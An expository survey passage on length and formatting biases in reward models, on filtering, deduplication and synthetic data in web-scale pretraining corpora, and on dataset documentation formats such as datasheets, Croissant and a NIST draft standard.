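In preference data, the accidental patterns are usually length and formatting. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, separates these from correctness. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the test's makers start with a better and a worse answer and produce each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing each version of the better answer with each version of the worse one gives nine comparisons. In three of them the better answer has the more elaborate style, in three the styles match, and in three the worse answer is more elaborate. A reward model that based its scores only on style and favored the more elaborate one would get the first three right, score at chance on the next three, and get the last three wrong, for an average of 50%.

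This repair also has a drawback. Land and Bikel found that some of RM-Bench's labels are doubtful when the "better" answer is very short, because a detailed answer with a small flaw may be more useful. A reward model that prefers the detailed answer might then be right.

Length doesn't always determine which answer a reward model prefers. *PIKA* (2025) reports that when a reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts, the chosen answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The model picked the longest answer 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Some of that excess may be justified, since a longer answer can be more complete.

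Removing one bias from a reward can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

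Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference training. None had enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias rather than shifting it or overcorrecting. A reward model can pass a test on a fixed set of answers and still fail when training produces different kinds of answers. The researchers therefore recommend also checking the answers that the trained model writes, and measuring confidence and flattery as well as length.

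## Does cleaning web-scale data make better models?

Wrong labels in fine-tuning and reward data can do measurable harm, but most of the text that language models train on has no labels to correct. Developers therefore judge the quality of a pretraining corpus by training two models that differ only in their data and comparing their test scores. By this standard, cleaning clearly helps at the budgets developers have today. But measured quality depends on which tests developers choose, and text that is useless to a small model can be useful to a larger one.

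### From web pages to training text

Most public corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of website snapshots begun in 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) tested each step of the usual cleaning process on 96 of these snapshots.

The first step is to extract the text from each page's code. Common Crawl supplies ready-made plain text, but it includes many menus and other repeated page elements. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained on this text with models trained on text from two other extraction programs. Averaged over 22 tests, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, the model trained on the ready-made text scored 20.7, and the other two scored 24.1 and 24.5.

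A language classifier then picks out the English pages, and simple rules remove those that repeat themselves or contain almost no ordinary words such as "the" and "with". Developers next remove duplicates, and may then train a classifier to score each document and keep only the best. For FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, a Llama model rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching. The team trained a small model to imitate these ratings and kept the pages it scored at 3 or higher.

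| Stage of FineWeb | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Extraction, language identification and basic rules | 36 trillion |
| Removal of duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Further rules (FineWeb) | 15 trillion |
| Educational classifier (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

When Google built C4, an earlier corpus, it deleted every line that didn't end in punctuation. This rule improved scores on one test more than any of C4's other rules, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. Penedo and colleagues looked for rules that would remove less text by comparing more than 50 statistics between a better and a worse version of the same snapshot. They settled on three rules, which together removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

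### Removing duplicates

Identical documents are easy to find, but many web pages differ only in a date or a place name. MinHash, a common way to find near-duplicates, breaks each document into overlapping runs of words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both. A hash function turns each document's runs into one number, and two documents get the same number with probability *s*. For FineWeb, the team used 14 groups of eight such functions and treated two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in any group:

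P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Documents with a similarity of 0.5 match about 5% of the time, those at 0.75 match 77% of the time, and those at 0.9 almost always match.

C4's creators had already removed some duplicates, but Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs repeated more than 60,000 times. They trained models of the same size on C4 with and without the remaining duplicates. After one pass through the original C4, 1.9% of the tokens a model generated without a prompt belonged to long passages copied from the training data, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% for models trained without the duplicates. Those models predicted new text at least as well, though they had seen less data. The clearest benefit was less copying, which matters for privacy, rather than greater ability.

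Removing more duplicates isn't always better. Penedo and colleagues first removed them across all 96 snapshots, working backward from the newest, and the resulting model was hardly better than one trained with the duplicates left in. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that survived was worse for training than the 90% they had deleted. An old page survived only if no later snapshot had a similar one. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so this method deleted their older copies, and what survived included many advertisements and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot worked much better, even though it left many copies of lasting pages.

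### Experiments that change only the data

Companies often keep secret how they prepare their training data, and models from different developers differ in many ways besides their data. Li and colleagues therefore built a public testbed with 240 trillion tokens of raw web text and a fixed training procedure for each model size, so participants can change only the data.

In one set of experiments, a model with 1.4 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) scored 27.5 when its training data was cleaned only with rules and deduplication. Keeping only the pages that other sites link to most lowered the score to 26.1. The best filter, a simple word-based classifier, raised it to 30.2. The classifier's examples of good text were answers to instructions, written mostly by a language model, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. With a larger model, replacing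 these examples with Wikipedia lowered the score from 41.0 to 35.7.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, scored 64% on MMLU. Its average over 53 tests was similar to that of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computation to train. The two models differed in more than their training data, so the comparisons within the testbed are better evidence of the data's effect.

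Later experiments found further gains. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) combined three classifiers and added model-written questions and answers. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) also adjusted the mix of topics and formats. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports gains from further filtering DCLM, which was already heavily filtered.

| Change in the data | Model size | Test | Before | After |
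|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu (Penedo and colleagues) | 1.7 billion | MMLU | 33% | 37% |
| | | ARC, school science | 46% | 57% |
| DCLM to the best part of Nemotron-CC (Su and colleagues) | 8 billion | MMLU | 53.4% | 59.0% |
| | | Average of ten | 57.0% | 60.1% |
| Basic cleaning to FineWeb-Edu's filter (Wettig and colleagues) | 1 billion | Average of nine | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| The same filter with an adjusted mix | 1 billion | Average of nine | 54.2% | 56.2% |
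| Random to filtered sample of DCLM (*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*) | 1.3 billion | Overall average | 55.6% | 58.1% |

*TBDFiltering* (2026) describes a similar comparison with Gemma 3 models trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens. Models trained on its filtered data also did better than models trained on a random sample, on eight common tasks. So many teams using different designs have found gains, typically of a few points, that chance is an unlikely explanation.

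### Does the filter choose text that resembles the test?

FineWeb-Edu's filter in large part measures a page's topic and format. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, and measured how the filter changed the mix. Reproducing that mix without scoring individual pages for quality kept up to 84% of the filter's gain. The mix was also similar to one they had optimized for MMLU, with more science and academic writing. In their experiment, the filter raised MMLU scores by 4 points but lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, by 1.5. The mix of topics and formats accounted for much less of the gain from DCLM's classifier.

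A gain can come mostly from one test, as a comparison by Su and colleagues shows. They trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, and it beat Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU and by 0.5 on an average of ten tests. The MMLU lead accounts for almost all of the difference in the average, and Llama was ahead on six of the other nine tests.

Filters can favor test-like text even when their designers only wanted good writing. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain why with the score that an ideal classifier would give to a document *x*:

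score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_good is how likely the document is in the trusted collection, and p_web is how likely it is in the crawl. Suppose one document has a p_good of 4 and a p_web of 4, and another has a p_good of 1 and a p_web of 0.1. The first scores 0.5 and the second 0.91, although the first is more typical of the trusted collection. The classifier therefore selects text that is unlike the rest of the web. In the experiments, stricter filtering usually raised scores on ARC-Easy, a science test, but with most of the trusted collections it eventually made the models worse at predicting the trusted text itself. The highest-scoring part of a trusted collection was also the part most like ARC-Easy.

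Classifiers can also select leaked test questions. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 benchmark questions with their answers among 99,965 web documents and ranked them all with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier put every hidden question from MMLU and from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, in the top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would make any such question already in the crawl about 20 times as common in the training data. The team found the exact text of 24% of MMLU questions in the training data of OLMo 2, which included DCLM, but only 1% in its predecessor's training data. The 24% is a rough estimate of contamination, because some matches were generic wording such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and the search missed some leaked questions that were formatted differently.

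However, leaked questions don't seem to explain DCLM's results. When Li and colleagues removed the MMLU overlaps they could detect and retrained the model, its score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. Paraphrased questions could have escaped the search.

Godey and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by filtering for clear, accurate and well-organized writing instead of educational value. A language model judge rated their models' prose above that of comparable models, but their models scored poorly on benchmarks. The filter may not have caused the low scores, because their most strictly filtered text did about as well as FineWeb-Edu in a small controlled trial, and the full models also differed from the comparable models in other ways.

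*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports separate results for the benchmarks its filter targeted and those it did not. On DCLM, the filter added 3.3 points on the targeted benchmarks and 1.0 on the others. On FineWeb-Edu, it added 2.5 and 1.7. Filtering therefore also helps on benchmarks it does not target, but an average over only the targeted ones overstates the benefit.

### What filters remove

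C4's makers also deleted any page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Jesse Dodge and co-authors found in 2021 that this filter had removed about 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% in white-aligned English. The filter also removed many pages about gay and lesbian people, including inoffensive ones.

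Filtering with a classifier has a similar effect, even though it doesn't use a list of words. The classifier used to make FineWeb-Edu reduced the amount of text on topics such as entertainment, travel and business, and models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted African American English from Twitter less well than models trained on FineWeb. A benchmark of exam questions doesn't detect this loss.

General rules also work badly on technical text. C4's filters removed any page with a curly bracket, which excluded a lot of code. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that common rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in its web collections for science, code and mathematics. That is about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the unique text in the model's training mixture. The developers instead sorted pages by subject and used different filters for each subject. Su and colleagues found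 that the usual rules discarded 18% of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly, so they applied the rules only to text with low ratings.

Even toxic text can be useful in training data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compares small models trained with and without posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Making 4chan 10% of the data raised one measure of toxicity in the models' writing from 41.4 to 49.5. But when the researchers steered the model away from toxicity by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote, the figure fell to 16.3, lower than with any other method they compared. This may be because a model has to represent toxic language clearly before anyone can suppress it. Without steering, the added 4chan data makes the model more toxic, and even with steering, toxicity rose again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the data.

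### What audits found

Developers can't learn what is in a corpus from scores, so auditors have to examine it. Dodge and co-authors found unexpectedly large amounts of patent text in C4, some of it machine-translated, as well as test examples. Lee and colleagues report that up to 14.4% of the examples in various standard tests appeared in C4 word for word, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

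Corpora in less common languages were much worse. For *Quality at a Glance*, Julia Kreutzer, Isaac Caswell and co-authors worked with volunteers to examine 205 collections, each in a single language. At least 15 had no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. Even people who didn't speak a language could often spot the problem. The usual doubts about over-filtering hardly apply to these languages, because a model can't learn a language from text in another.

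LAION-5B is a list of nearly 6 billion links to captioned images that developers had used to train image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected of being child sexual abuse material. Outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION, the nonprofit that made the list, withdrew it and in August 2024 released Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched records from child-protection groups.

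Fewer than one in a million links were involved, so removing them would not noticeably change a model's scores. The reason to remove them is the harm to the children in the images. Matching against records finds only material that someone has already identified, and copies of the old release remain in circulation after the new one comes out.

### Text written by models

When good web text runs short, developers can have a model write more. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes the main methods. A model can rewrite a web page in the style of an encyclopedia, turn it into questions and answers, or write a textbook from an outline.

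The source of the improvement is hard to identify. The best part of Nemotron-CC, which raised MMLU by 5.6 points over DCLM, is nearly half model-written questions and answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares several ways of rewriting web text. Without rewriting, DCLM's well-chosen web text averaged 13.77 across a set of tests. Only rewriting text as questions and answers, the format most like a test, clearly helped, raising the average to 14.58. Concise rewrites, encyclopedia-style rewrites and lists of facts all scored between 13.1 and 13.2, and extracting the knowledge from a page scored 11.81.

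*It's All Training* (2026) reports a much larger effect. The researchers trained three 600-million-parameter models, one on an entirely model-written corpus, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDF documents. The model trained on model-written text scored 16 to 17 points higher than the other two on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones. Its corpus already included instructions and answer formats, while the other two models couldn't give valid multiple-choice answers until they were briefly trained on examples. The gap remained after that training, so format doesn't fully explain it. But the Wikipedia model trained on the same roughly 9 billion tokens 17 times, and neither comparison used the strongest filtered web corpora. The result is good evidence that small models can learn efficiently from model-written text, but weaker evidence that such text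 is better than the best web data.

### When to repeat good text

Strict filters leave too little text for the largest models. Under a common guideline of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion, and Su and colleagues estimate that only about 1 trillion of those are unique. A developer training a model of that size must therefore either repeat the good text several times or add poorer text.

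The usual rule of thumb is that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as useful as new text, a finding for which other researchers cite *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Later passes still help, but less each time. For a very small model with only 100 million tokens to learn from, the best number of passes was 59. Developers follow the rule. For example, the models in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) were first trained on four passes through 570 billion high-quality tokens.

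One rough way to choose a corpus is by how many times a training run would go through it. A run of 15 trillion tokens would go through the unique data in FineWeb-Edu about 75 times and in DCLM 15 times, but through all of Nemotron-CC only 2.4 times. Su and colleagues designed Nemotron-CC for runs of this length, though in short runs they got better results with the strictest selection of data.

How many times filtered text is worth repeating also depends on the quality of the alternative. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that repeating DCLM's text can do worse than a single pass through the larger, less filtered collection it came from, once there are fewer unique tokens than the guideline of 20 per parameter. But in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), training on carefully selected German text for well over four passes still beat training on new text chosen at random.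 Doubling the training on the selected text from 100 to 200 billion tokens raised a one-billion-parameter model's score by another 2.1 points.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied how filtering affects models when computation is not a constraint. They applied five filters to a random 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, then trained models of various sizes on the filtered and unfiltered text until the models stopped improving or the budget ran out. The smallest model did better on most of the filtered sets than on the unfiltered text. With enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more predicted text best when trained on everything, including the spam and the pages in other languages.

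The team then added junk on purpose. Pages of random letters did little harm to large models, and adding new web pages with the words in random order even improved them. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". False statements would be more harmful, because a model trained on many pages that say the capital is Copenhagen will learn it. In a small check of four subjects, however, the team found at least ten times as many documents supporting the right answer to a test question as contradicting it.

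The experiment is somewhat unfair to strict filters. DCLM's filter keeps 2.1% of the raw text, so the models trained repeatedly on only about 14 million tokens. To address this, the team repeated the comparison between unfiltered text and a milder filter with up to 10 billion tokens, and large enough models still did better with the unfiltered text. Extrapolating from this trend, the team predicts that training on all 240 trillion tokens of the crawl would beat training on the filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, and the full crawl is 24,000 times larger than any collection they tested.

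Filtering should therefore keep improving models for some years, even if the prediction is right. Mohri and colleagues add that model-written text could delay the crossover further by giving developers more good text to train on before they need lower-quality text.

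## What should dataset documentation contain?

Someone who knows how a dataset was built can easily predict some of its flaws, such as the hospital cues in the pneumonia X-rays or the confused dog breeds in ImageNet. A user who has only the images and labels may not notice them. Documentation gives users this background, and researchers have proposed several forms for it.

### The datasheet

The best-known form of dataset documentation is the *datasheet*, a set of questions that a dataset's makers answer in writing. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers publish each component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Its datasheet has just over 50 questions in seven groups.

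| Group | What it asks, for example | Flaw the answers can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who made and funded the dataset, and for what task? | A mismatch between the original purpose and a new use |
| Composition | What larger set is it a sample of? Does it have known errors? | An unrepresentative sample, duplicates, wrong labels |
| Collection | Where did the data come from, and did people consent? | Missing consent, or a cue tied to one source |
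| Preprocessing and labeling | How did the makers clean and label the data? Did they keep the raw version? | A filter that removed some groups' writing, or lost individual votes |
| Uses | For which tasks is the dataset unsuitable? | Foreseeable harm or invalid conclusions |
| Distribution | What licenses and outside restrictions apply? | Sharing that the original source forbids |
| Maintenance | Is there a list of corrections? How will users learn that a version is obsolete? | Errors that persist, and withdrawn data that stays in use |

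Gebru and colleagues advise dataset makers to read all the questions before collecting any data. Once a dataset is finished, its makers may be unable to reach the people in it to ask for consent, or to recover individual annotators' votes that nobody saved.

The researchers tested early drafts on two well-known datasets and with product teams at two large US technology companies. The product teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers moved them into the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about compliance with factual ones. The datasheet therefore has questions about whether people consented and what wording they saw, but not about whether the collection was legal.

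Surprisingly few of the questions cover labeling. Composition has 16 questions, while preprocessing, cleaning and labeling share three. None of the questions asks how many annotators labeled each example, how often they agreed or what instructions they had. A dataset maker can therefore answer every question without giving these facts, although a careful one will include them when describing the labeling.

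Gebru and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains, and its authors can't foresee every misuse. People who scrape data from the web often can't find out who wrote it. A frank answer may also expose a company to legal risk or reveal trade secrets, so companies have a reason to be vague.

### Weak and informative answers

Suppose a team publishes 10,000 comments from a news site. Three annotators judged whether each comment was toxic, and their majority vote became the label. The table shows two versions of a short datasheet for this dataset.

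| Question | Weak answer | Informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is it a sample of? | Online comments. | Comments posted on one US news site from January to June 2025. We drew 5,000 at random, and 250 of these are toxic. We chose another 5,000 because they contained words from a list of insults, and 2,150 of these are toxic. |
| How did you label it? | Qualified annotators labeled every comment. | We hired 60 US crowdworkers and assigned three to each comment. All three agreed on 7,400 comments. Of the 2,400 comments labeled toxic, 1,300 had one dissenting vote. We include every vote and our guidelines. |
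| Does it contain errors? | Some labels may be noisy. | Two trained reviewers relabeled 500 random comments without seeing the votes. They rejected 40 labels, mostly on insults in slang that the crowdworkers had missed. |
| What should nobody use it for? | Please use it responsibly. | Do not use it to delete comments without human review, or to train filters for gaming chat, which has more slang. |

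The weak answers may all be true, but a reader can do nothing with them. The informative ones allow several calculations.

The sampling answer shows that toxic comments make up 24% of the dataset but only about 5% of ordinary comments on the site. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. On the dataset's 10,000 comments, it flags 1,920 toxic comments and 760 harmless ones, so 72% of its flags are correct. On 10,000 ordinary comments, it would flag 400 toxic comments and 950 harmless ones, so 30% of its flags would be correct. A moderation team that saw only the 72% figure would badly underestimate how many harmless comments the classifier would flag.

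The labeling answer is enough to calculate Krippendorff's alpha. The three annotators split on 2,600 of the 10,000 comments, and each split means that two of the three pairs of annotators disagree. Observed disagreement is therefore 0.26 × 2/3 = 0.1733. Annotators cast 3 × 1,100 toxic votes on comments they unanimously labeled toxic, 2 × 1,300 on comments labeled toxic by a split vote, and 1,300 on comments labeled harmless by a split vote. The total is 7,200 of 30,000 votes, or 24%, so the disagreement expected by chance is 2 × 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.3648. Alpha is 1 − 0.1733/0.3648, or about 0.525, well below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.667. More than half of the "toxic" labels (1,300 of 2,400) also depend on a two-to-one vote.

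The reviewers found an error rate of 8%, with a margin of about 2.4 points, so between 560 and 1,040 of the 10,000 labels are probably wrong. With that many wrong labels, a one-point lead of one classifier over another can't be trusted.

### Formats for other purposes

A full datasheet takes a long time to write and read, but several alternatives are shorter or more specialized. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed *data statements* in 2018 for language data, where a system's quality depends on whose language it learned. Also in 2018, Sarah Holland and co-authors proposed the *dataset nutrition label*, a standard summary modeled on the labels on food packaging. Google released its Open Images collection with a *data card*, which Gebru and colleagues describe as a lightweight datasheet. Mahima Pushkarna and co-authors developed the format further in 2022. That year, Mark Díaz and co-authors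 proposed *CrowdWorkSheets* for documenting annotation.

| Format | Main reader | Purpose | What it could add for the toxicity dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data statement | Someone deciding whether language data suits a group of users | Describe who wrote and labeled the text, and in what variety of the language | The dialects of the commenters and annotators |
| Nutrition label | Someone comparing several datasets | Show the main facts and statistics at a glance | The share of toxic comments in each half |
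| Data card | People with different roles and expertise, such as engineers and managers | Summarize a dataset's origins, contents and suitable uses | A short overview for the site's moderation team |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Dataset makers planning annotation, and later users of the labels | Record decisions about the annotators, their task, their pay and how their labels were combined | Why the team chose these 60 workers, and whether it wanted their personal views or a fixed rule |

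CrowdWorkSheets best covers the labeling details missing from the datasheet. A data statement would be more useful for explaining the missed slang, since few annotators may have spoken the commenters' dialect. But with only 60 annotators, a list of their ages, hometowns and native languages could identify individuals, so the team might have to publish totals for the whole group.

### What a program can read

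Search engines and training programs need documentation in a more regular format than people do. *Croissant* (2024) introduced such a format, which the industry consortium MLCommons maintains. It extends schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites already use to describe datasets to search engines. A Croissant file lists a dataset's general details, its files and the structure of its records, and can mark which column holds the labels. A program can then find and load the dataset without custom code.

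MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) defines the current version, 1.1, published in January 2026. According to the Open Data Institute, its additions include machine-readable records of where data came from and rules for its use. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format* (2024) describes a separate extension that covers "responsible AI" topics, such as labeling and limitations, in fields whose names start with "rai:".

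The table shows how a few fields might look for the toxicity dataset.

| Field | Entry | A program can check | A program can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `license` | Link to a Creative Commons license | Whether the link works | Whether the team had the right to grant the license |
| `sha256` | A 64-digit code calculated from the file | Whether a downloaded copy matches the original | Whether the file's contents are true |
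| `dataType` for the label column | True or false | Whether every label has that form | Whether the labels are right |
| `rai:dataAnnotationAnalysis` | "All three annotators agreed on 7,400 comments." | Whether the field has text | Whether the annotators worked independently |
| `rai:dataLimitations` | "Annotators missed insults in slang." | Whether the field has text | Whether the team left out a worse problem |

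The toxicity team published every vote, so someone could also write a program to confirm the figure of 7,400. A general checker couldn't do this from a sentence of free text.

Even simple automated checks can immediately catch errors that people easily overlook. The specification's own example, a simplified description of the PASS image dataset, has 32-digit codes in its `sha256` fields, half the correct length. It also lacks the creator and publication date that the specification requires.

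In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced that dataset papers must now include a minimum set of responsible-AI fields. Authors can use NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* to see which fields are missing. All four weak answers from the toxicity datasheet could pass a check for missing fields, because each one puts some text in the field. Reviewers still have to judge whether the text is informative.

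Programs can also help to write documentation. *Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a tool for datasets that their owners can't upload elsewhere, such as medical records. The tool works out a dataset's structure from its files but includes responsible-AI information only if the user supplies it. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in 30 fields from each of 102 dataset papers. Volunteers compared the entries with the papers, and 83.4% of their ratings were "correct". The true accuracy may be lower, because the volunteers saw the model's entry before judging it, and people tend to accept suggestions. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can extract information that is missing from the paper.

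Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want the questions to make dataset makers reconsider their choices while they can still change them. A model that fills in the form afterward removes that opportunity. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, prefers interactive tools that prompt a person for answers, but argues that even lower-quality automatic documentation is better than none. That is reasonable for the many old datasets whose makers have moved on to other work. For a new dataset, a program could fill in the file sizes and column types and leave the questions about purpose and limits to the people making it.

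### A draft standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began drafting a standard for documenting AI datasets and models in 2025. That September, NIST asked reviewers of its *Extended Outline* (2025) how to balance detail and flexibility, and which parts to require. In July 2026, Amironesei and Dunietz set out the first full draft in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026).

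The draft's dataset template requires only one of its seven fields, identification. It recommends governance as well as composition and origin, and makes intended use, usage rights, evaluation, and maintenance optional. A document that only identified the toxicity dataset could therefore conform to the basic template.

The draft also has a stricter default *profile*, a version of the template with more detailed fields and requirements. It requires a description of the dataset's contents and origin, and recommends describing the annotation process, including how the makers handled agreement between annotators. A separate field on quality control is optional. If the dataset has an intended task, the makers must also report how they assessed the dataset's quality and suitability, and what they found. The toxicity team would have to report some evidence of quality, but could leave out the low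 alpha.

The standard would be voluntary and is not close to adoption. NIST accepted comments until September 16, 2026, and does not appear to have released a final version by early December. It plans to send the final text to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. If that committee and its international counterpart take up the proposal, their members could still change it substantially.

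One dispute is whether documentation should cover whole AI systems, which combine models with filters and other software. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the center asked NIST for clearer guidance on documenting such systems. The July draft still leaves them out, on the grounds that documentation practices for them are less mature. This gap matters to the toxicity dataset's users because the harm from a wrong label depends on whether a classifier deletes a comment or sends it to a moderator.

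### Documenting an evaluation

A datasheet for a test set describes the questions and answers, but a score also depends on how someone runs the test, including the choice of grader. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, propose a questionnaire of 27 questions to record such choices, some mandatory and some recommended. It has five parts:

- **Context:** who made the evaluation, when and for what purpose.
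- **Scope:** which abilities or properties it is meant to measure.
- **Structure:** where the questions and reference answers came from, and whether they change over time.
- **Method:** who or what judges the answers, and what access to the model the test needs.
- **Alignment:** the evidence that the results are reliable and valid, including checks for contamination.

The part on structure would show whether a model wrote the reference answers, which could favor similar models. The part on method would identify the grader. Neither would reveal errors in the answer key that were still unknown, such as those auditors later found in FrontierMath.

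Bordes and colleagues at Meta filled in Eval Factsheets for ImageNet, the programming test HumanEval, and MT-Bench, in which a language model judges conversations. These cases show that the form suits different kinds of test, but not that it helps readers choose better tests. Eval Factsheets is a research proposal rather than a formal standard. NIST is working on a separate standard for AI testing, but as of July 2026 it had only an outline, and it plans a general framework rather than rules for particular methods.

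### Free text or fixed fields?

Fixed fields make datasets easy to search and compare, and they make missing information easy to notice. Free text can explain why a number is misleading. For example, "Annotators per comment: 3" is a useful entry, but it doesn't show that one worker labeled a fifth of the comments.

Free text is hard to reuse. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, tried to turn ten datasheets and ten similar documents about models into structured requirements for engineers. They found plenty of relevant information, but also repetition and uneven detail. One datasheet stated that there were no corrections yet and that its authors would list them when necessary. The researchers counted this as half relevant because it described the current state but guaranteed nothing. Of the three structured formats they tried, only the most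 detailed captured the specifics engineers would need to build a system.

People can interpret the same fixed field differently. Arda and colleagues used Gwet's AC1 to measure how well their volunteers agreed on whether entries were correct. Agreement was 0.96 for the field that records whether a dataset is continuously updated, but only 0.45 for the analysis of annotations. For "publisher" it was −0.09, worse than chance, because some volunteers took the word to mean the website hosting the data, and others the conference or the authors' institution. Filling in a form is a kind of annotation, so it also needs clear guidelines.

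The NIST draft allows either approach within a field, or a mixture. That seems right, as long as the numbers go in fixed fields. A dataset maker can record an error rate, the size of the sample behind it and the number of annotators as separate values, then use free text to explain how the reviewers defined an error.

### One form or many?

A general form lets users compare unrelated datasets, but it can leave out what matters most in a particular field. Gebru and colleagues expect dataset makers to adapt their datasheet questions. Appel wants to add a section on security, since attackers can tamper with training data. A hospital might need more detail on consent. A team whose data changes every hour can't write a new datasheet each time. But every added section makes a form longer and harder to keep current, and separate forms for every field would make datasets from different fields hard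 to compare.

NIST uses profiles to try to get both benefits. Anyone can write a profile that adds fields to the common template or makes optional ones compulsory, but no profile can remove a basic requirement. In the draft's example, a profile for medical datasets would probably require a privacy policy, while one for astronomical images would leave it optional. Anyone claiming conformity must specify whether they mean the basic template or a particular profile, and readers need to check which, because the basic template requires so little.

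There is also no agreement on who should decide what goes into these forms. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, worry that committees are too slow for a fast-moving field. They propose regularly comparing the draft templates with the documentation people actually write, and they started with the pages for nearly 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The comparison could reveal topics that a committee has overlooked. But it would be a poor guide to what a template can drop, because people often leave out the limitations of their own work, which later users most need to know.

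## Is documentation written, and does it help?

Researchers who label data for their own studies often leave out basic facts about the labeling. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, randomly sampled 200 of about 26,000 papers on machine-learning classification, published between 2013 and 2018 across the sciences and humanities. Of the 200, 141 presented a new classifier, and 45 of those appeared to use labels that people had assigned for the study. At least four members of the team searched each paper for details of the labeling and settled disagreements by discussion.

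| Detail | Papers without it, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| How the labelers were trained | 38 (84%) |
| What the labelers received for their work | 31 (69%) |
| Whether several people labeled the same item | 31 (69%) |
| How many labelers there were | 29 (64%) |
| What instructions they had | 22 (49%) |
| Who they were | 19 (42%) |

Only six of the 45 papers reported that more than one person labeled every item, and only three of those six gave a measure of agreement. Those three are 7% of the 45 papers, whereas 52% of the text-dataset papers in Klie and colleagues' sample gave such a measure. Some difference is expected, since labeling is the main subject of a dataset paper and only one step in an applied study. Researchers may have taken steps they didn't report, but readers can't judge how careful the labeling was if the paper doesn't describe it.

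### Dataset pages

Many users know a dataset mainly from the page where they download it. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 7,433 of them (30.9%) had a dataset card with any text, though these accounted for 95% of downloads. Among datasets with cards, 86% of the 100 most downloaded had text in all five sections of the site's template, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. The section on social impact, biases and limitations got the least attention, making up 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards.

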